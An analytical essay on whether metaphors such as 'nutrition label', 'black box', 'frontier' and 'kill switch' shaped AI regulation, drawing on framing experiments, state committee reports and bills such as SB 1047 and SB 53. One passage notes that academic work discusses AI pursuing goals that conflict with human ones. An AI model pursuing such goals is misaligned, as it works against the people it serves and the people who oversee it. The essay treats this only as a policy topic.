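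The fear that watermarks could be used to trace users is the hardest complaint to settle. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, and the published method has no place for such information. But a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could identify the author of a text by trying each key, and no outside test would reveal the practice. There is no evidence any company does this. An independent audit of the keys could settle the question, but no body exists to conduct one.

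### The label on medical software

Marks on content indicate only whether AI generated it. American health officials wanted doctors to have more detailed information about AI tools, and journalists soon called it a "nutrition label" for AI.

The nutrition label requirement comes from HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the federal office that certifies electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified record software that comes with a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a dangerous infection, has had to let users look up 31 facts about the tool. These include its purpose, uses to avoid, its training data, how the developer checked it for fairness, its test results and when it will next be updated. The rule sets no minimum performance, and it does not require anyone to fill in the label for a tool that a hospital builds itself or buys separately.

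Food labels work because they use standard units, and US regulations set the serving sizes and laboratory methods. Shoppers can therefore compare two soups and choose the one with less salt. To check a label, inspectors combine 12 packages and test the mixture. The label breaks the rules if the mixture contains over 20% more sodium than the label states.

HTI-1 doesn't prescribe a measure of performance, so two developers can report different ones. Even the same measure can mean different things in different hospitals. Suppose a label truthfully states that a tool flags 80% of infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

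| Ward of 1,000 patients | Infected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| General | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

If a doctor on the general ward trusts the label, six out of seven alarms they follow up will be false, even though everything on the label is true. The tool's figures can also change when it is used somewhere new. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of cases at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It scored 0.63 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

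The most useful line on the label would be the result of a test at a hospital that did not supply the training data. The HTI-1 rule includes that line but lets the developer mark the information as unavailable, whereas a food company can't leave out the sodium content on the grounds that it hasn't measured it.

The comparison with food also suggests the wrong reader for the label. A doctor seeing a patient is not choosing between tools, because the hospital has already bought one. The committee that buys the software could compare products, ask why a line on the label was blank, and test the tool on the hospital's own patients before switching it on.

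In December 2025 the same federal office proposed removing the requirement, by then called "model cards", as part of a broad cut to its certification rules. Without it, hospitals could still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small clinic has much less power to insist on them than a large hospital chain.

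## Did the metaphors cause these effects, or only accompany them?

Something other than the phrase "nutrition label" must explain why the American rule on medical prediction software has no standard measure of performance. Food labels use standard units, so officials who took the comparison seriously would have prescribed some for software too. The faults that accompany "black box", "frontier" and the other phrases may not come from the metaphors either.

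Drafters may settle on a rule first and then choose a metaphor to win support for it, or hurry and inexperience may produce both the metaphor and the bad rule.

### A theory of metaphor in law

Novelli and colleagues, who criticise "black box" and "hallucination" as misleading, also offer a general theory of how metaphors affect law. They don't treat every metaphor as a mistake, because people can only make sense of something as unfamiliar as AI by comparing it to familiar things. But they hold that metaphors affect which risks lawmakers notice, who gets authority over those risks and how legal doctrine develops. They also think metaphors create *path dependence*, where early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Suppose a statute, its guidance and the first judgments all treat opacity as a property of the model. A lawmaker who would rather regulate how a lender chooses its pass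 mark then has to persuade everyone to start again.

Their other example is the word "intelligence", which encourages people to personify software and judge it by the most typical intelligent thing they know, a human being. Novelli and colleagues think this leads to wrong assumptions about whether software acts for itself, when it only simulates competence with language, a much narrower ability. The Pentagon's 2018 definition, with its comparison to human thought, fits this account well, but the one Congress adopted in 2020 fits it badly because it kept the word "intelligence" without the comparison.

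Novelli and colleagues used cognitive linguistics, the study of how language reflects the way people think, to trace these ideas through technical, legal and public discussion. This kind of analysis can show that a law's wording matches a metaphor, but showing that lawmakers would have written something else without the metaphor would require a comparison or a record of how they decided.

This kind of work also tends to produce strong claims. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse political texts typically reported stronger effects, in the direction the metaphor suggests, than scholars who measure readers' responses. The text analysts also tended to study more negative and extreme metaphors, which may explain part of the difference.

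### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

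In another group, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" had almost the same effect, with 71% of "beast" readers and 54% of "virus" readers favoring enforcement. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers wanted to look further into policing or prisons, but it made no difference when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people take in the facts that follow it. If so, a metaphor would influence a legislator most in her first briefing, before she has heard much else about AI.

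Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked participants for their preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word the report used. On a scale from 0 (only reform) to 2 (only enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in one experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the other. Three of the experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the last had 1,026.

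In that last experiment, 52% of the "beast" readers who saw the original text put an enforcement measure first, against 58% of the "virus" readers, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on one answer, neighbourhood watch programmes. Their earlier participants had rated these programmes as closer to enforcement, but new ratings in 2014 put them closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the answer, the "beast" readers were about five points more inclined towards enforcement. They had a good reason for the change, but the finding is fragile because its direction depends on how that one answer is classified.

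They also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between more police patrols and school reform. The "beast" readers chose patrols 61.0% of the time, and the "virus" readers 53.4%. Republicans and Democrats in the same test differed by 22 points. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described a metaphor's effect as larger than the gap between the parties.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reproduced the main effect of the 2011 study. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies of political metaphors with 34,783 participants and found a small effect. They expressed it as:

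d = (average answer with the metaphor − average answer without it) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled result was d = 0.11, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who read the metaphor would lean further in its direction than someone who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

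Most of that effect came from studies in which the whole message followed a metaphor's logic, such as election coverage entirely about who is ahead, whether or not it uses the word "race". The average effect in those studies was 0.22, compared with 0.04 in studies that varied only the metaphorical words. Journal articles also reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers, so the true effects may be smaller.

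These results suggest that a single word in a bill's title probably persuades few people by itself. A hearing that treats AI throughout as a race between countries could have more effect. But most participants in such experiments read a short text and answered a few questions, while legislative staff may work on a bill for months and hear from people who dislike its metaphors.

### Experiments on AI

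*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two descriptions of AI in a nationally representative survey. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference. The survey asked about developing, funding and banning AI, which is close to policy, but the choice between hope and disaster is much cruder than any choice a legislative drafter faces.

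Another experiment dealt more directly with regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The messages used no metaphor, which suggests that information about AI's effects can change people's policy views without one.

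*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that state legislators in the United States found narratives about AI as persuasive as expert information. This supports the idea that lawmakers don't learn only from technical briefings. But the narratives were stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects, not metaphors.

Metaphors can also reveal opinions that people already hold. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and analysed 11,790 answers. The metaphors and the warmth, competence and human qualities they implied together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may have distrusted AI first and picked the word to match.

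Advocates choose metaphors deliberately. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers listed what a good description of AI needed to do, devised metaphors and other frames to do it, and tested them with 8,255 people. An advocate who uses a phrase chosen this way at a hearing had an aim before choosing the metaphor. The phrase may still persuade someone, but its appearance beside a policy is not evidence that it inspired the policy.

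### What state committees wrote

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, identified 31 American states that had set up committees to study AI before legislating, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published one. They coded what each report discussed and compared the risks it mentioned with those in a large collection of academic work.

The committees often explained AI by comparing it with older technologies. Illinois's committee likened generative AI to "electricity and the internal combustion engine", and Massachusetts's drew lessons from the space race. Some reports never defined AI. Others used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without explaining them, and sometimes gave equally vague advice, such as Arkansas's recommendation to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI".

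The study by Migineishvili and colleagues can't show whether the grand comparisons caused the vague advice, because the researchers read committee reports, not statutes, and interviewed no one. The comparisons may have caused it, since knowing that AI resembles electricity doesn't tell anyone which uses of it need which rules. But the researchers suggest that committee members turned to analogies because they lacked the knowledge to distinguish one kind of AI from another, and that inexperience could explain the vague advice on its own.

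Their findings on who took part suggest another explanation. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Across the 18 states, the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and many presented its spread as inevitable. A committee that hears mostly from companies selling AI might well write such a report whatever metaphors it used.

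The same language can also accompany opposite policies. Vermont's committee called AI a "technological revolution" in 2020 and recommended no new state regulation. Colorado had already passed the broadest AI law in the country when its task force used nearly the same phrase in its 2025 report. The task force wanted that law to define "consequential decisions" more precisely.

The vocabulary of the frontier-model laws does not seem to have come from these committees. Few of their reports discussed cyberattacks or weapons, and none discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the academic sources did. California and Illinois, which both had committee reports, later passed laws aimed largely at such dangers.

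Reed (*Human like or a tool?*, 2025) proposed to study statutes directly by comparing the metaphors in the EU's AI Act with those in the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Reed planned to look for descriptions of AI as human-like or as a tool, and to examine how they affect the law's approach to accountability and liability. Reed described this as research in progress and reported no findings.

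The comparison will be hard to interpret because the two acts have different purposes, which may explain the differences in their language. The American act mainly coordinates federal research, while the European one regulates products and can lead to fines. Both define AI much as the OECD does, so a shared definition does little to determine the rest of a law. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be a better comparison, because both impose safety duties on developers.

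### Other causes

Lobbying and bargaining explain many of the changes in AI bills better than metaphors do. Critics got SB 1047's test for covered models narrowed while the word "frontier" stayed in the title, so the word can't explain that change. It may help explain why both versions concentrated on the largest models. New York dropped its distillation clause after technology companies lobbied the governor. IFOW notes that corporate lobbying is not always transparent, so outsiders see only part of the lobbying and bargaining.

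Copying explains much of the rest. The same threshold of 10^26 operations applied to "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's order, "covered models" in SB 1047 and "frontier models" in SB 53, although the names suggest a weapon, an insurance policy and an expedition. Copying is a kind of path dependence, as Novelli and colleagues would expect. But it doesn't require anyone to find the phrase persuasive, because a drafter short of time can reuse another legislature's definition.

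Old rules can also fit new technology badly when no metaphor is involved. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), policymakers spent a decade building rules around predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants. Generative AI differs in its training, outputs and chain of suppliers, so many of those rules don't suit it.

*Mind The Gap* compares eleven legal and policy texts on AI agents with the documentation of six developers, and attributes part of the mismatch to human-like language. For example, Britain's data-protection regulator warns that an agent's purposes may be "too wide". The paper argues that regulators should look at the agent's permissions, because an agent can reach only the data and tools its developer allows. The metaphor of an agent with its own purposes draws attention to the wrong place here, unless the regulator meant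 the purposes that people set for the agent.

But the paper finds an equally serious gap in the AI Act, which has no special definition of agents. The Act relies on a system's "intended purpose" and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", yet an agent may take steps that nobody planned or foresaw. Neither term compares software with a person, so human-like language can't be the cause of this gap.

Sometimes regulators simply needed something they could measure. The EU and the United States used different words, "systemic risk" and "frontier", but both chose training compute as the measure for the same practical reasons.

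A shared outlook could also have produced both the metaphors and the rules. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) trace technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems, in the EU's approach between 2019 and 2025. If officials held that belief before they drafted anything, it could have led them to both optimistic language and a voluntary code for the largest models. In that case, removing the metaphors would change little.

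### One phrase, several rules

If a metaphor caused a rule, laws that use the phrase should tend to make the choices it suggests, and laws without it should make them less often. The record is mixed:

| Phrase | What it suggests | A text that follows the suggestion | A text that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | The law should track the most advanced models | EU AI Act, whose legal category is "systemic risk" | SB 53, which uses the word but sets a fixed threshold |
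| Black box | The trouble lies inside the model | Article 13 of the AI Act, on interpreting a system's output | The 2022 US credit circular, which holds the lender responsible for using the model |
| Hallucination | Errors are accidents | The FTC's proposed policy statement | The Munich judgment against Google |
| Kill switch | One control stops every copy | None of the bills that would have required a shutdown | SB 1047's June 2024 draft, which exempted many downloaded copies |

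"Frontier" is the clearest case. California used the word without following its meaning, while the EU followed the meaning but used a different term. The American duty to give reasons is older than the phrase "black box", so the phrase can't have caused it.

The kill-switch metaphor misled people other than those who wrote the bill. SB 1047's drafters had already exempted many downloaded copies. A committee analysis later promised that none would contain a permanent switch, presumably to reassure readers who had pictured one. The metaphor probably influenced the argument over the bill and perhaps the wording of its amendments. But the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to liability for other people's uses, so the bill might have changed in much the same way without the metaphor.

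The FTC's proposal is better evidence for Novelli and colleagues' argument, because the agency's policy depends on the idea of an accidental error. But the agency would have needed a similar way to distinguish accidental errors from others, whatever it called the errors.

These contrasts don't prove that metaphors have no effect. Many smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do, but smoking still makes the disease more likely. To measure whether metaphors have a similar influence, researchers would need many legislatures that used different metaphors but were otherwise alike, and they have only a handful, which differ in almost everything.

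### Records that would show influence

Dated drafts are the most useful evidence. If a phrase shaped a clause, it should appear in a briefing or hearing before the clause does, and the new wording should make sense only to someone thinking of the metaphor. A requirement that every downloaded copy contain a switch would have been a sign of this. Copying from another bill leaves different traces, such as the stray reference to a "full shutdown" that Montana's bill seems to have taken from California's.

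Committee analyses can show why legislators made a change, and California publishes them at several stages of a bill. They record only the reasons staff were willing to put in writing, so researchers should read them alongside letters from companies and campaign groups. If a sentence from a company's letter appears in the next draft, lobbying is a simpler explanation than the metaphor. Researchers could also compare the transcripts of the Senate hearings that Leach studied with the bills that followed.

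Interviews with drafters would help if researchers asked which alternatives the drafters considered and why they dropped each one, then checked the answers against the drafts. Asking whether a metaphor influenced them would not help, because drafters may not know. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, even people who couldn't remember whether they had read "beast" or "virus" gave answers that matched the word they had read. A drafter may sincerely deny an influence that existed, or blame a metaphor for a clause that came from another state's bill.

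An experiment could test the claim more directly. Researchers could give legislative staff the same technical briefing, then ask half of them to write a clause requiring a "kill switch" and the other half to write one requiring a way to stop a model on its developer's own computers. They would then count how many clauses in each group deal with copies that other people hold. If the effect were as small as in the 2015 crime experiment (61.0% against 53.4%), they would need about 660 drafters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so they would have to recruit from many legislatures.
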